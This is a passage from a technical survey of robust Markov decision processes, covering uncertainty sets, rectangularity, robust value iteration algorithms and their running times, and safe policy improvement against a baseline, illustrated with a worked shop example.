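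For example, suppose an action leads to one of three states with values 0, 0 and 1. The set only needs to contain a distribution that gives the third state no more probability than P* does, because how P* divides the rest between the other two states doesn't affect the return. A confidence region also has to cover the uncertainty about that division, and an L1 ball large enough to do so lets the adversary take more probability away from the third state.

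Petrik and Russell give two reasons why a confidence region is larger than necessary. It protects against every value function and gives a lower bound for every policy, all at once, but the planner will deploy only one policy, with one value function. Russel and Petrik, in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, call the standard sets "too conservative to be practical".

The shortcut is easier to justify in a Bayesian analysis, where the log and the value function computed from it are fixed and only P* varies. In the frequentist analysis behind Weissman's inequality, each new log would produce a different value function, whose errors depend on the errors in that log. Because of this selection effect, a frequentist planner has to cover every value function the data might produce, which introduces the factor 2^S.

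### Fitting the set to the value function

Petrik and Russell turn this argument into an algorithm called RSVF, short for "robustification with sensible value functions". For a value function v, a pair (s,a) and a set of posterior draws, the algorithm computes the average of v over next states under each draw. It then finds a level g such that all but a fraction δ/(SA) of these averages are at least g. Any distribution whose average of v is at most g is pessimistic enough for v. An uncertainty set is therefore adequate for v if it contains such a distribution.

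For one known value function, a single distribution would be enough, and the radius could be 0. The trouble is that the value function depends on the set, and the set is supposed to depend on the value function. RSVF gets around this by trial:

1. Start a list with one guess at the value function.
2. For each pair, find the smallest L1 ball that contains a pessimistic enough distribution for every value function on the list. Both the centre and the radius are free, and a linear program finds them.
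3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls to get a policy and a new value function.
4. If the balls are also adequate for the new value function, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and go back to step 2.

If the algorithm stops, then with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the return it reports is a lower bound on the true return of its policy. It may never stop, so Petrik and Russell suggest limiting the number of rounds and then using the ordinary credible ball at any pair that still fails the test.

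Their simplest experiment has one action and five possible next states, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They drew the true distribution from a uniform prior, simulated 200 data sets of each size and asked for 95% confidence. A method no more cautious than necessary would report too high a value about 5% of the time. The standard ball and the credible ball never did, while RSVF did at the intended 5% rate. The posterior mean model, which has no robustness, came closest to the true value on average but gave no meaningful protection.

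Petrik and Russell also tested RSVF on two full MDPs: RiverSwim and a 20-state population model in which a manager decides each period whether to treat a growing species. Over 100 repetitions, RSVF's bounds were again tighter than those from the credible ball, clearly so on RiverSwim. However, every robust method, including RSVF, had a violation rate of 0% in both problems. Petrik and Russell acknowledge that this is still too cautious, since the guarantee allows a 5% failure rate.

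The experiments are limited as evidence. Petrik and Russell plot the gap between the best possible true return and the return that each method guarantees, so a smaller gap means a tighter guarantee but not necessarily a better policy. They also gave every state the same number of samples, and in the single-action tests they drew the true transition probabilities from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used. The benefit will probably be smaller when the logged data cover the states unevenly and the prior is doubtful. Even in theory, the benefit can be arbitrarily large or small, depending on the prior.

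### Weighting the L1 norm

RSVF moves and resizes the ball, while *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) changes its shape. The paper starts from the percentile criterion, the highest return that some policy achieves with posterior probability 1 − δ. A planner would ideally compute this exactly, but doing so is NP-hard, and a robust MDP gives a lower bound on it.

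How far the robust bound falls short depends on the span of the set. Write z(s') for the reward plus gamma times the robust value of next state s'. The span at a pair (s,a) is the difference between the highest and the lowest average of z that distributions in the set can produce. If the set contains P* with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, and δ is below one half, then

percentile criterion − robust return ≤ (largest span over all pairs)/(1 − gamma)

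and the left-hand side is never negative. So a set can be wide in directions that hardly affect z without weakening the guarantee. What matters is its width in the direction of z.

To narrow the set in that direction, Behzadian and colleagues replace the L1 distance with a weighted one:

sum over s' of w(s') × |p(s') − P-hat(s'|s,a)| ≤ e(s,a)

with the posterior mean in the role of P-hat, and weights proportional to |z(s') − c|, where c is a reference level such as the midpoint between the highest and lowest z.

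In the ordinary ball, moving probability x from state i to state j uses 2x of the radius whichever states are involved, so the adversary always moves probability from the best state to the worst. In the weighted ball, the same move uses an amount proportional to x × (|z(i) − c| + |z(j) − c|). This expression is never less than x × |z(i) − z(j)|, the damage to the average, so the damage per unit of radius never exceeds a fixed rate. Moves between states near the reference level c use little of the radius, but they also do little harm.

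The planner first solves the nominal problem to get a value function, then finds the radius that an ordinary L1 ball would need, computes the weights, and computes the radius again for the weighted ball. It must recompute the radius because changing the weights can push P* out of the set. The weights may not be the best ones, since they come from the nominal value function and not the final robust one, but the guarantee still holds because it depends only on the recomputed radius. An infinite weight on a next state rules that state out, so the weights can also encode knowledge about impossible transitions.

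Behzadian and colleagues illustrate the method with an action that leads to one of three final states, with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Under their posterior the first two states have a mean probability of 0.48 each. Most of the uncertainty is about how the roughly 96% divides between them, which doesn't affect the return. An ordinary ball must still be large enough to contain this uncertainty, and the adversary can then use the whole radius to shift probability to the state with reward −1. They report that weighting raises the reward guaranteed at 80% confidence from −0.06 to 0.16. The example is more useful as an illustration than as a measure of the gain, because the 0.16 looks slightly too high. The exact 20th percentile of the expected reward under this posterior is about 0.15, and no valid guarantee can exceed it.

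They took the measurements on five standard test problems with δ = 0.05. The table shows how far the guaranteed return falls below the nominal return, as a fraction of the nominal return's absolute value. A value of 0 would mean the two returns are equal, and a value of 1 means the gap is as large as the nominal return itself.

| Problem | States | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, optimised weights | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, optimised weights |
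|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 6 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 10 | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 50 | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 30 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With Bayesian sets, the weights reduced the shortfall by a geometric mean factor of 2.8. The reduction was largest on cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and almost zero on the inventory problem. With frequentist sets, the average factor was 1.6, but nearly all of the reduction came from RiverSwim and machine replacement. On the three larger problems, the frequentist guarantee was poor both before and after weighting.

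The frequentist sets use a new version of Weissman's inequality, in which the radius must satisfy

2 × S × A × [sum over i from 1 to S − 1 of 2^(S − i) × exp(−N(s,a) × e²/(2 × w_i²))] ≤ δ

where w_1 is the largest weight, w_2 the next largest, and so on. The planner finds the smallest such e numerically. The powers of 2 are still there, which helps to explain why the larger problems gained so little. Behzadian and colleagues say themselves that frequentist bounds of this kind are generally useful only with a large number of samples. The inequality also requires weights that don't depend on the data used for the radius, while in their experiments they used one data set for both. The frequentist gains therefore don't come with a strict guarantee.

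A weighted ball takes a little more work to optimise over than an ordinary one, but fast algorithms exist for both.

### The cost of rectangularity

All these sets are sa-rectangular, so the adversary can pick the worst distribution at every state-action pair simultaneously. But the actual estimation errors at different pairs are usually independent or nearly so, and some will be favourable.

Suppose a project has 25 stages. Each succeeds with an estimated probability of 0.8, based on 400 separate records, and each success earns 1. The project continues to the next stage either way, and there is no discounting. The expected total is 20. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, and because independent errors partly cancel, the standard error of the total is 0.1. A 95% lower bound on the total is about 19.84.

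A rectangular set gives a much lower figure. For the bounds to hold at all 25 stages with 95% confidence, each stage's bound can fail with probability at most 0.002, so the adversary can lower each stage's success probability by 2.88 standard errors, or 0.058. Doing this at every stage reduces the total to 18.56. The allowance for error is 1.44 instead of 0.16, almost nine times as large. Adding up errors that would partly cancel accounts for a factor of 5, and the union bound accounts for a factor of 1.75.

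If all 25 estimates shared a single error, for example because one faulty instrument had measured them all, the errors would not cancel. The correct bound would be about 19.18, and rectangularity would add no caution beyond that of the union bound. Rectangularity is therefore most overcautious when errors are independent. This effect probably explains part of the results for RSVF, which failed at exactly its 5% target rate with one state-action pair but never failed in a full MDP. Petrik and Russell expect non-rectangular sets to reduce the remaining caution.

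But if one error budget covers the whole model, the adversary's options in one state depend on how much of the budget it has used in others, and the recursion no longer works. Researchers have therefore looked for kinds of coupling that keep the problem manageable. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), Mannor, Mebel and Xu let the system depart from the nominal model only a limited number of times. In the project above, an adversary limited to five bad stages could lower the total by only 0.29. In *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018), Goyal and Grand-Clément build every next-state distribution from a small number of shared factors and place the uncertainty in those factors. A rival shop that hurts retention in every customer segment could be one such factor.

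Behzadian and colleagues' lower-bound theorem requires only that the set as a whole contains P* with posterior probability 1 − δ, so it also holds for non-rectangular sets and doesn't need a union bound. Their own construction still sets each radius separately with a union bound, which they describe as impractical when there are many states and actions.

Once the robust policy is fixed, a Bayesian planner can get a tighter bound on its return by drawing complete transition models from the posterior, computing the policy's return in each, and taking the 5th percentile. Apart from sampling error, this is a 95% lower bound, and it needs no rectangular set or union bound. In the 25-stage project, it would be close to 19.84. The tighter bound may justify deploying a policy that the planner would have rejected using the rectangular bound. It can't improve the policy, because the planner still chose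 it against an adversary that could pick the worst transitions in every state at once.

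## Computing the best policy against the worst model in the ball

Rectangularity lets the planner find the worst case one state-action pair at a time, using a single table of values. The planner can't try every combination of policy and model, because 36 states and 4 actions already allow nearly 5 × 10²¹ deterministic policies, and the ball contains infinitely many models.

### The robust Bellman equation

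In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation defines the optimal value of a state: the reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, for whichever action makes this sum largest. The robust version replaces that average with the lowest average the ball allows:

v(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + gamma × [min over p in the ball at (s,a) of the sum over s' of p(s') × v(s')] }

Computing the right-hand side at every state from some guess at v is a robust update.

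The equation has exactly one solution because each update brings any two guesses closer together. Let D be the largest difference between guesses u and v at any state. Under the distribution that is worst for v, the average of u is at most D higher than the average of v. The worst case for u is therefore at most D above the worst case for v, and the same holds with u and v swapped. Choosing the best action can't widen this gap, and discounting multiplies it by gamma, so the updated guesses differ by at most gamma × D. If u and v both solved the equation, the update would leave them unchanged, giving D ≤ gamma × D. Gamma is less than 1, so D must be 0. Repeated updates from any starting guess converge to the solution because each update multiplies the largest remaining difference by at most gamma.

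The maximising actions in the equation form a deterministic stationary policy. With those actions fixed, v solves the equation for the policy's worst-case value. That equation also has only one solution, so the policy achieves v. No other stationary policy does better. An update cannot lower another policy's worst-case values, because it maximises over actions at each state. Further updates never lower them either, and the values converge to v.

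Randomising doesn't help either. The adversary still picks the worst distribution for each action separately, so a randomised choice is worth a weighted average of what the single actions are worth, which can't exceed the best of them. (The recursion needs the adversary to work against one policy. Minimising robust baseline regret, which involves two policies, is NP-hard.)

### Finding the worst distribution by sorting

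The minimum inside the equation is a linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are linear, but for an unweighted L1 ball the planner can solve it without a general solver. Suppose an action leads to three states with values 10, 5 and 0, and the simulator gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average value of 6.5.

With a radius of 0.4, the adversary can move 0.2 of the probability, half the radius. It does the most damage by moving this from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0. The worst distribution is therefore (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and the average falls to 4.5.

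In general,

loss in average value = (e(s,a)/2) × (highest value − lowest value)

provided the best state has a probability of at least e(s,a)/2 in the simulator. No distribution in the ball does more damage, since none moves more than half the radius and no move costs more than the full spread of values.

If the best state has less probability than the adversary can move, the adversary takes all of it and then takes from the next best state. With a radius of 1.2 in the example, it can move 0.6. It takes 0.5 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one, which leaves (0, 0.2, 0.8) and an average of 1. The loss is 5.5, compared with 6 from the formula. Further increases in the radius therefore do less harm as the radius grows. At 1.6 all the probability is on the worst state, so increasing the radius further has no effect.

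The full procedure is:

1. Sort the possible next states by value, including any that have probability 0 in the simulator.
2. Set the amount to move at half the radius, or at all the probability outside the worst state if that is less.
3. Take this amount from the best state, then the next best, and so on.
4. Add it all to the worst state.

### Robust value iteration in the shop

Robust value iteration repeats the robust update until the values settle. In the shop, a lapsed customer is worth 0, so the spread of values is just v(active). Keep the newsletter radius at 0.1 and let the voucher radius vary. The two actions are then worth

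newsletter: 10 + 0.9 × 0.75 × v(active)

voucher: 8 + 0.9 × (0.9 − half the voucher radius) × v(active)

and the new v(active) is the larger of the two. The table starts from the nominal value of 42.1.

| Voucher radius | First sweep: newsletter, voucher | Second sweep: newsletter, voucher | Final v(active) | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4, 42.1 | 38.4, 42.1 | 42.1 | Voucher |
| 0.1 | 38.4, 40.2 | 37.1, 38.8 | 34.0 | Voucher |
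| 0.2 | 38.4, 38.3 | 35.9, 35.7 | 30.8 | Newsletter |
| 0.4 | 38.4, 34.5 | 35.9, 32.2 | 30.8 | Newsletter |

The choice changes at a voucher radius of about 0.16. If the estimate stayed at 90%, the shop would need roughly 480 voucher records to shrink the radius that far, six times as many as it has.

The action that leads in an early sweep isn't always the one the planner finally chooses. If the shop had started from a value of 0 with a voucher radius of 0.1, newsletters would have led for the first four sweeps, because they earn more in the first month, and vouchers would have overtaken them in the fifth. A planner therefore needs a rule for when to stop. Ho and colleagues prove that if one more update would change no value by more than x, the policy chosen in that update is within 2x/(1 − gamma) of the robust optimum. This bound is 20x at gamma = 0.9 and 400x at gamma = 0.995.

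The error shrinks by a factor of gamma in each sweep, so cutting it to a tenth takes 22 sweeps at gamma = 0.9 and about 460 at gamma = 0.995. An ordinary sweep takes on the order of S²A operations, since it averages over S next states for each of the S × A state-action pairs. Chow and colleagues put the total for ordinary value iteration at order S²A/(1 − gamma) and for the robust version at S³A log S/(1 − gamma). But if rewards depend only on the state and action, the ranking of next states is the same for every pair, so one sort per sweep is enough. Robust value iteration then takes the same order of operations per sweep as ordinary value iteration.

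### Weighted balls and the homotopy method

In a weighted ball, moving one unit of probability from state i to state j normally uses up w(i) + w(j) of the ball's radius. The adversary has to compare this amount with the damage from each move, so sorting states by value is no longer enough.

Ho and colleagues solve this with a homotopy method, which starts with a ball of radius 0, containing only the simulator's own distribution, and tracks the solution as the radius grows. At any moment, probability moves between exactly two states, from one to the other. The method lists the possible pairs of states, sorts them by damage per unit of radius, and, in that order, shifts as much probability as possible between each feasible pair.

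Their example has four next states with values 2.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 0, probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and weights 1, 1, 2 and 2.

| Move | Damage per unit of radius | Probability moved | Radius used so far | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 1.30 |
| State 1 to state 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| State 2 to state 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| State 3 to state 4 | 0.375 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
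| State 2 to state 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0 |

The adversary first moves probability to state 2, although state 4 is worse, because state 2 has a lower weight. It then moves the same probability on to state 4. This uses only 1 unit of radius per unit of probability, because returning state 2 to its original probability frees some of the radius. Later the adversary takes more probability from state 2, reducing it below its original value, and this uses the full 3 units of radius per unit of probability.

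A plain version of the method sorts all pairs of states, which takes on the order of S² log S operations. In tests it was no faster than a good commercial solver. Discarding receivers that can't be optimal made it faster. A state never needs to receive probability if another has both a lower value and a lower weight. With equal weights, only the state with the lowest value remains as a receiver, so the method reduces to the sorting procedure and takes on the order of S log S operations. The worst-case bound for a general linear-programming solver is about S^4.5.

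### One budget for all actions in a state

In the s-rectangular sets of Ho and colleagues, the L1 errors of all actions in a state must sum to at most a single budget, which the adversary divides among the actions before it sees which one the policy takes.

In the earlier example, the adversary has a budget of 0.4 for active customers. If the shop always sends newsletters, the adversary uses the whole budget to lower newsletter retention from 0.8 to 0.6, and the worst-case return is 21.7. If the shop always sends vouchers, the worst-case return is 21.6. But if the shop sends each treatment to a random half of its customers, average retention falls only from 0.85 to 0.75, however the adversary divides the 0.4. The worst-case return is then 9/(1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or 27.7, which is more than a quarter higher than with either treatment alone.

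To compute such a policy, Ho and colleagues work out how much budget the adversary needs to hold the value of every action to a target u or less. The homotopy method gives the budget needed for each action, because it records the lowest average value for every size of ball. If the sum of these budgets is within the adversary's total budget, the state's worst-case value is u or lower. Otherwise, it is higher than u. Bisection on u then halves the range of possible values at each step.

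In the shop, suppose the current estimate of v(active) is 27.7. Holding both treatments to 28.5 takes 0.12 of the budget for newsletters and 0.15 for vouchers, a total of 0.27, so the adversary can go lower. Holding both to 27 would take 0.51, which is over the budget. Holding both to 27.7 takes exactly the full budget of 0.4, so the adversary can go no lower.

The answer also determines the action probabilities. The planner mixes the actions on which the adversary spends its budget, giving each a probability inversely proportional to how much a little more budget would lower its value. The adversary then gains nothing by shifting budget between them. In the shop, extra budget lowers the value of both treatments equally, so each gets probability one half. If extra budget can't lower the value of one of these actions any further, the planner can choose that action every time.

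With equal weights, the running time of exact bisection for each state is roughly S × A times a logarithmic factor. The corresponding bound for a linear-programming solver grows as S × A to the power 4.5, because the solver must handle all actions in one large program.

### Partial policy iteration

Value iteration tries every action in every sweep, which is wasteful when there are hundreds of actions and the best one rarely changes. Policy iteration instead evaluates the current policy, then improves it with one update over all actions.

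In the robust problem, evaluating a policy means finding the worst model for it. The policy is fixed, so only the adversary has choices to make. This makes evaluation an ordinary MDP in which the adversary's actions are the distributions in the ball and its reward is the planner's loss. Exact evaluation at every round is slow, but Ho and colleagues note that several natural shortcuts loop forever on some inputs, including versions that improve the policy with an ordinary update instead of a robust one.

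Partial policy iteration evaluates each policy only to within a tolerance, which it tightens every round. If it multiplies the tolerance by a factor smaller than gamma each round, its per-round convergence to the robust optimum is at least as fast as value iteration's guaranteed rate. The policy can temporarily get worse before it converges. An earlier method, robust modified policy iteration, uses a fixed number of value-iteration steps for each evaluation and applies only to sa-rectangular sets.

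### Measured running times

Ho and colleagues compared their updates with Gurobi 9.0, a leading commercial solver, on two problems with gamma = 0.995. In the inventory problem, a retailer decides how much to order, and the largest version has 1,000 states and about 375 actions. Cart-pole has only two actions, and each leads to few next states. The table shows how many seconds 200 robust updates of every state took.

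| Problem and weights | States | sa-rectangular: Gurobi | sa-rectangular: homotopy | s-rectangular: Gurobi | s-rectangular: bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, equal | 100 | 14.0 | 0.02 | 24.7 | 0.06 |
| Inventory, equal | 500 | 583 | 0.36 | 1,716 | 19.7 |
| Inventory, equal | 1,000 | over 10,000 | 20.0 | over 10,000 | 52.0 |
| Inventory, unequal | 1,000 | 4,071 | 109 | 3,752 | 163 |
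| Cart-pole, equal | 4,000 | 23.4 | 1.9 | 23.3 | 1.8 |

The gain depends heavily on the problem. It is about 1,600-fold for the sa-rectangular inventory problem with 500 states and equal weights, 37-fold with 1,000 states and unequal weights, and 12-fold for cart-pole. The 20 seconds for 1,000 states looks too long, because doubling both states and actions should multiply the time by about nine, but it rose more than fiftyfold.

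A separate test measured the time to solve the whole problem, with every method using the fast updates. For the inventory problem with 1,000 states, unequal weights and sa-rectangular sets, value iteration took 394 seconds, robust modified policy iteration 14 and partial policy iteration 7. With equal weights, the times were 8.7, 0.23 and 0.59 seconds, so robust modified policy iteration, an older method, was the fastest. With s-rectangular sets and equal weights, partial policy iteration cut the time from 218 seconds to 14. Ho and colleagues claim an overall speed-up of up to four orders of magnitude, which seems to come from multiplying the gains in the two tests.

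They also solved the inventory problem only approximately, stopping when an update changed no value by more than 0.1. At this discount factor, that guarantees a policy whose value is within 40 of the optimum. They let the adversary use only next states that have positive probability in the simulator, so the sets were smaller than plain L1 balls.

### Worst-case guarantees from 2026

Theoretical work in 2026 has asked how many operations an exact solution can take at most. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if this number has a polynomial bound in the size of the problem that doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities and rewards have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) covers balls that limit the error in each single probability. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust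 Markov Decision Processes*, improve the known bounds for those sets and for L1 balls. For sa-rectangular L1 sets with a fixed discount factor, their bound on robust policy iteration is of order

(SA − S + 1) × (S⁴ + S²A)

The first factor comes from counting inferior actions, of which there are at most SA − S. Each policy update multiplies the remaining error by at most gamma. After enough updates, the error is too small for the policy to include the worst action it started with, so that action never returns. This is guaranteed after 29 updates at gamma = 0.9, but only after 1,196 at gamma = 0.995. The number of updates is part of the constant that the formula leaves out.

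The second factor accounts for the computation needed to evaluate a policy and choose the next one. It relies on the same fact as the sorting method, that the worst distribution in an unweighted ball depends only on the order of the next states by value. In a weighted ball, the worst distribution also depends on the sizes of the differences between those values, and the S⁴ in the bound becomes S⁷.

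Zhong and Ye also construct a single linear program whose solutions are exactly the robust optimal policies. They write out a whole run of policy iteration as linear constraints, because a direct formulation would multiply the adversary's unknown probabilities by the unknown values and so wouldn't be linear. The approach doesn't extend to s-rectangular sets in general, because an s-rectangular problem with rational data can have a single optimal policy with irrational probabilities, which no linear program with rational coefficients can return.

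### Robustness as a penalty

While the best next state has enough probability, the sorting rule makes the worst-case value of an action equal to its nominal value minus

gamma × (e(s,a)/2) × (highest value − lowest value)

Robust planning can therefore be seen as nominal planning with a penalty for uncertain transitions. In statistics, adding a penalty to make a solution less sensitive to the data is called regularisation.

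Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove an equivalence of this kind for balls in any norm. If only the rewards are uncertain, the penalty depends on the policy alone. Many learning algorithms already include such a term, for example one that favours policies with more random choices, so they already have some protection against errors in the rewards. Uncertain transitions add a penalty that also depends on the value function. For an L1 budget e shared by all actions in a state, it becomes

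gamma × e × (largest absolute value of v) × (largest action probability)

The last factor explains again why randomising helps against an s-rectangular set: an even split between two actions halves the penalty.

This penalty is larger than the one from sorting because Derman and colleagues define the ball differently. They limit the size of the error but don't require the altered probabilities to add up to 1, so their adversary can remove probability from a good state without putting it anywhere else. In the three-state example with values 10, 5 and 0, their formula gives a loss of 4 before discounting, twice the true worst case. Their loss also depends on where the scale of values starts, so adding 100 to every value raises it to 44, while the loss from sorting stays at 2.

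The missing constraint also limits the radius. If the altered probabilities can add up to 1 + e, the next step can be weighted by as much as gamma × (1 + e), and the values converge only if this weight is below 1. For L1 balls, e must stay below 0.11 at gamma = 0.9 and 0.01 at gamma = 0.99, but the 36-state problem needed about 6,600 samples per pair to reach a radius of 0.1. The proofs also need a condition that Derman and colleagues leave open how to interpret. For the Euclidean ball they mainly study, it requires the radius at each state to be no larger than the smallest transition probability there, so it allows no uncertainty at a state where the simulator gives some next state probability 0.

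In a test on a 5 × 5 grid, the regularised method found its policy in 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.01 for ordinary planning and about 100 for robust planning. The robust method tested there solved a minimisation problem numerically at every update. For an L1 ball, sorting finds the exact worst case and avoids most of that computation, so the penalty adds little when the planner has a table of probabilities. The penalty is more attractive for norms that have no fast exact method, and for learning algorithms to which it is easy to add.

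## What the robust policy guarantees and the nominal policy does not

For any policy pi, write low(pi) for its worst-case return, the minimum of rho(pi, P) over all models P in the uncertainty set. If the set contains P*, then

low(pi) ≤ rho(pi, P*)

because P* is one of the models over which the minimum runs. Nothing in this argument depends on how the planner came to consider pi. The inequality holds for every policy at once, so it also holds for the policy that wins a search over all of them.

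The simulated return rho(pi, P-hat) can be higher or lower than the true return, and choosing the policy with the highest simulated return tends to select one whose simulated return is too high. In the shop, if the ball contains P*, newsletters earn at least 30.8 and vouchers at least 21.6. Their simulated returns, 35.7 and 42.1, are not guaranteed.

This protection requires choosing a larger radius in advance. The union bound behind the radius covers every state-action pair, so the planner can compare a thousand policies without further correction. Evaluating a thousand policies on held-out data and picking the best would instead require correcting for a thousand comparisons. The smaller sets from RSVF lack this property.

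### Why overestimates cost more than underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, put the argument in a general form. Suppose a planner gives each policy a score and picks the policy with the highest one. The true return of the chosen policy is at least its score minus the largest overestimate that the scores contain, and its score is at least that of any other policy. Therefore

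loss ≤ [minimum over pi of rho(pi*, P*) − score(pi)] + [maximum over pi of score(pi) − rho(pi, P*)]

The first bracket is small if at least one good policy has a score that isn't much too low, but the second is small only if no policy has a score that is much too high. A planner can therefore badly underrate hundreds of policies without harming its choice, as long as it doesn't badly underrate every good one, while a single large overestimate can ruin the choice. Buckman and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, so a better proof could not remove this asymmetry.

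If the score is the simulated return, the second bracket covers every policy, including ones that no sensible person would try. A small guaranteed loss then requires enough data to evaluate all of them. If the score is low(pi) and the ball contains P*, there are no overestimates and the second bracket is never positive. Write pi_0 for the robust policy. Its loss satisfies

loss of pi_0 ≤ rho(pi*, P*) − low(pi*)

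The data now only need to be informative about the optimal policy. In fact, good coverage of any one good policy is enough, because for every policy pi

rho(pi_0, P*) ≥ low(pi_0) ≥ low(pi)

The robust policy can therefore fall short of any given policy by at most the gap between that policy's true return and its worst-case return. For newsletters in the shop, this gap is 35.7 − 30.8 = 4.9 if newsletters keep 80% of customers, as estimated.

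Buckman and colleagues describe a data set with a few expert runs and many random actions. A method that imitates the data would get worse as the number of random actions grows, but a pessimistic planner would still act much like the expert, because the random records don't make any bad policy look better than it is.

They also argue that nominal planning will usually come close to its worst case in practice. Good policies are rare and most policies have little data behind them, so the nominal planner is likely to pick one of these that it overrates. This is plausible when data are scarce, but it is an argument about typical problems, not a theorem. In the mail-order catalogue data, where records were plentiful, nominal policies lost only around 1% of the optimal value.

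Full pessimism also has a drawback. Buckman and colleagues study planners that subtract only a fraction alpha of the uncertainty from each policy's value. As alpha rises from 0 to 1, the weight on the largest uncertainty of any policy falls from 1 to 0, but the weight on the good policy's uncertainty rises from 1 to 2. They expect the best alpha to lie between 0 and 1.

### How far the nominal policy can fall

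Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) prove in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that in some problems the nominal policy's worst-case return is lower than the robust policy's by c/(1 − gamma), for a positive constant c. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − gamma), so this gap is within a constant factor of the largest possible gap, and in this sense the nominal policy can do as badly as an arbitrary one.

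Their proof uses an uncertainty set with only two models, but a small L1 ball can have the same effect. Suppose gamma is 0.99 and a machine has two modes. The slow mode earns 0.9 per step and never breaks the machine under any model in the ball. The fast mode earns 1 per step and caused no breakdowns in the data, but its radius of 0.02 allows a 1% chance of permanent breakdown per step. The nominal policy runs the fast mode because it is worth 100 in the simulator, while the slow mode is worth 90. In the worst case, the fast mode is worth only 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The robust policy runs the slow mode, which is worth 90 under every model in the ball.

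The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that they are common. It also compares the two policies by their worst case, which the robust policy maximises by definition, so only the size of the gap is informative. If the fast mode really never breaks the machine, the nominal policy earns 10 more than the robust one.

### Testing the robust policy against the baseline

A policy with the highest worst-case return can be unsafe, because it may earn less than the current policy. Suppose the shop has the same log but currently sends vouchers, and the robust policy is to send newsletters. If vouchers do keep 90% of customers, switching to newsletters lowers the return from 42.1 to 35.7. The lower bound of 30.8 for newsletters is correct, but it is below the 42.1 the shop was already earning.

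Petrik and colleagues therefore add a test to the standard robust method. The best-case return of a policy, high(pi), is the maximum of rho(pi, P) over P in the uncertainty set.

1. Solve the robust MDP to get the robust policy pi_0 and its worst-case return low(pi_0).
2. Compute the best-case return of the baseline, high(pi_B), over the same set.
3. If low(pi_0) is greater than high(pi_B), adopt pi_0. Otherwise keep pi_B.

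The second step can use the sorting procedure in reverse, moving probability from the worst next states to the best one.

If the planner adopts pi_0 and the ball contains P*, then

rho(pi_B, P*) ≤ high(pi_B) < low(pi_0) ≤ rho(pi_0, P*)

so the new policy is better than the baseline. If the planner keeps pi_B, the result is safe by definition. The method is therefore safe whenever the ball contains P*, which has probability at least 1 − δ.

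If the shop currently sends vouchers, its best-case return is 8/0.1 = 80, when every customer stays. The worst-case return of newsletters is 30.8, so the shop keeps sending vouchers and avoids the harmful switch.

The safety comes from the test, not from the robust optimisation. The same proof would hold if a planner applied the test to the nominal policy or any other policy. The advantage of the robust policy is that it has the highest worst-case return available, so it passes the test whenever any policy does.

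When several policies meet the safety condition, the robust one may not be the most attractive. Chow and colleagues propose a variant that maximises the simulated return subject to a robust version of that condition. The resulting policy depends on the states of both the real system and a simulated copy, so the simulator has to keep running after deployment.

Because Chow and colleagues take the baseline's return as known, their test compares low(pi_0) with that return instead of with high(pi_B). Suppose the shop currently sends newsletters and knows that they earn 35.7. Vouchers pass the test once their lowest plausible retention exceeds 86%, which takes about 2,000 voucher records if the estimate stays at 90%. If the shop does not know what newsletters earn, their best case is 42.6, and vouchers would fail even if the shop knew that voucher retention was exactly 90%.

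An independent check suggests that the test is hard to pass with small data sets. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, ran the robust method on a 5 × 5 grid and on randomly generated MDPs, and the robust policies failed the test every time. They reported the policies' performance anyway, but a planner who followed the method would have kept the baseline in every run, so the guarantee would have held only because the policy never changed.

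### Comparing the bounds on the loss

The lemma on compounding errors turns the lower bound into a bound on the loss. Between P* and another model in the ball, the lemma's bound doubles, so the gap between a policy's true and worst-case returns is at most

2 gamma R_max/(1 − gamma)² × e-bar(pi)

where e-bar(pi) is again the average radius over the states that pi visits in the true system. Applied to the optimal policy, this bounds the loss of pi_0 before any test.

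The test can add to the loss, because it may reject a good pi_0. Rejection means that low(pi_0) is no greater than high(pi_B). The baseline's true return can then be below low(pi_0) by at most the gap between its own best-case and true returns, which the lemma also bounds. Petrik and colleagues arrive at

loss ≤ the smaller of:

- 2 gamma R_max/(1 − gamma)² × [e-bar(pi*) + e-bar(pi_B)]
- the loss of the baseline

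When the baseline's return is known, rejection means that this return is at least low(pi_0), and the term e-bar(pi_B) disappears from the bound. Chow and colleagues give the resulting bound.

Petrik and colleagues describe the robust bound as tighter than the nominal one because it averages the radius over visited states, while the nominal bound uses the largest radius anywhere. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the proof for the nominal policy also contains averages and replaces them with the largest radius only in its last step. The table compares the bounds before that step. Each error term in the table must be multiplied by gamma R_max/(1 − gamma)².

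| Method | Error term | If every radius is e | Never worse than the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy | e-bar(pi*) + e-bar(pi_sim) | 2e | No |
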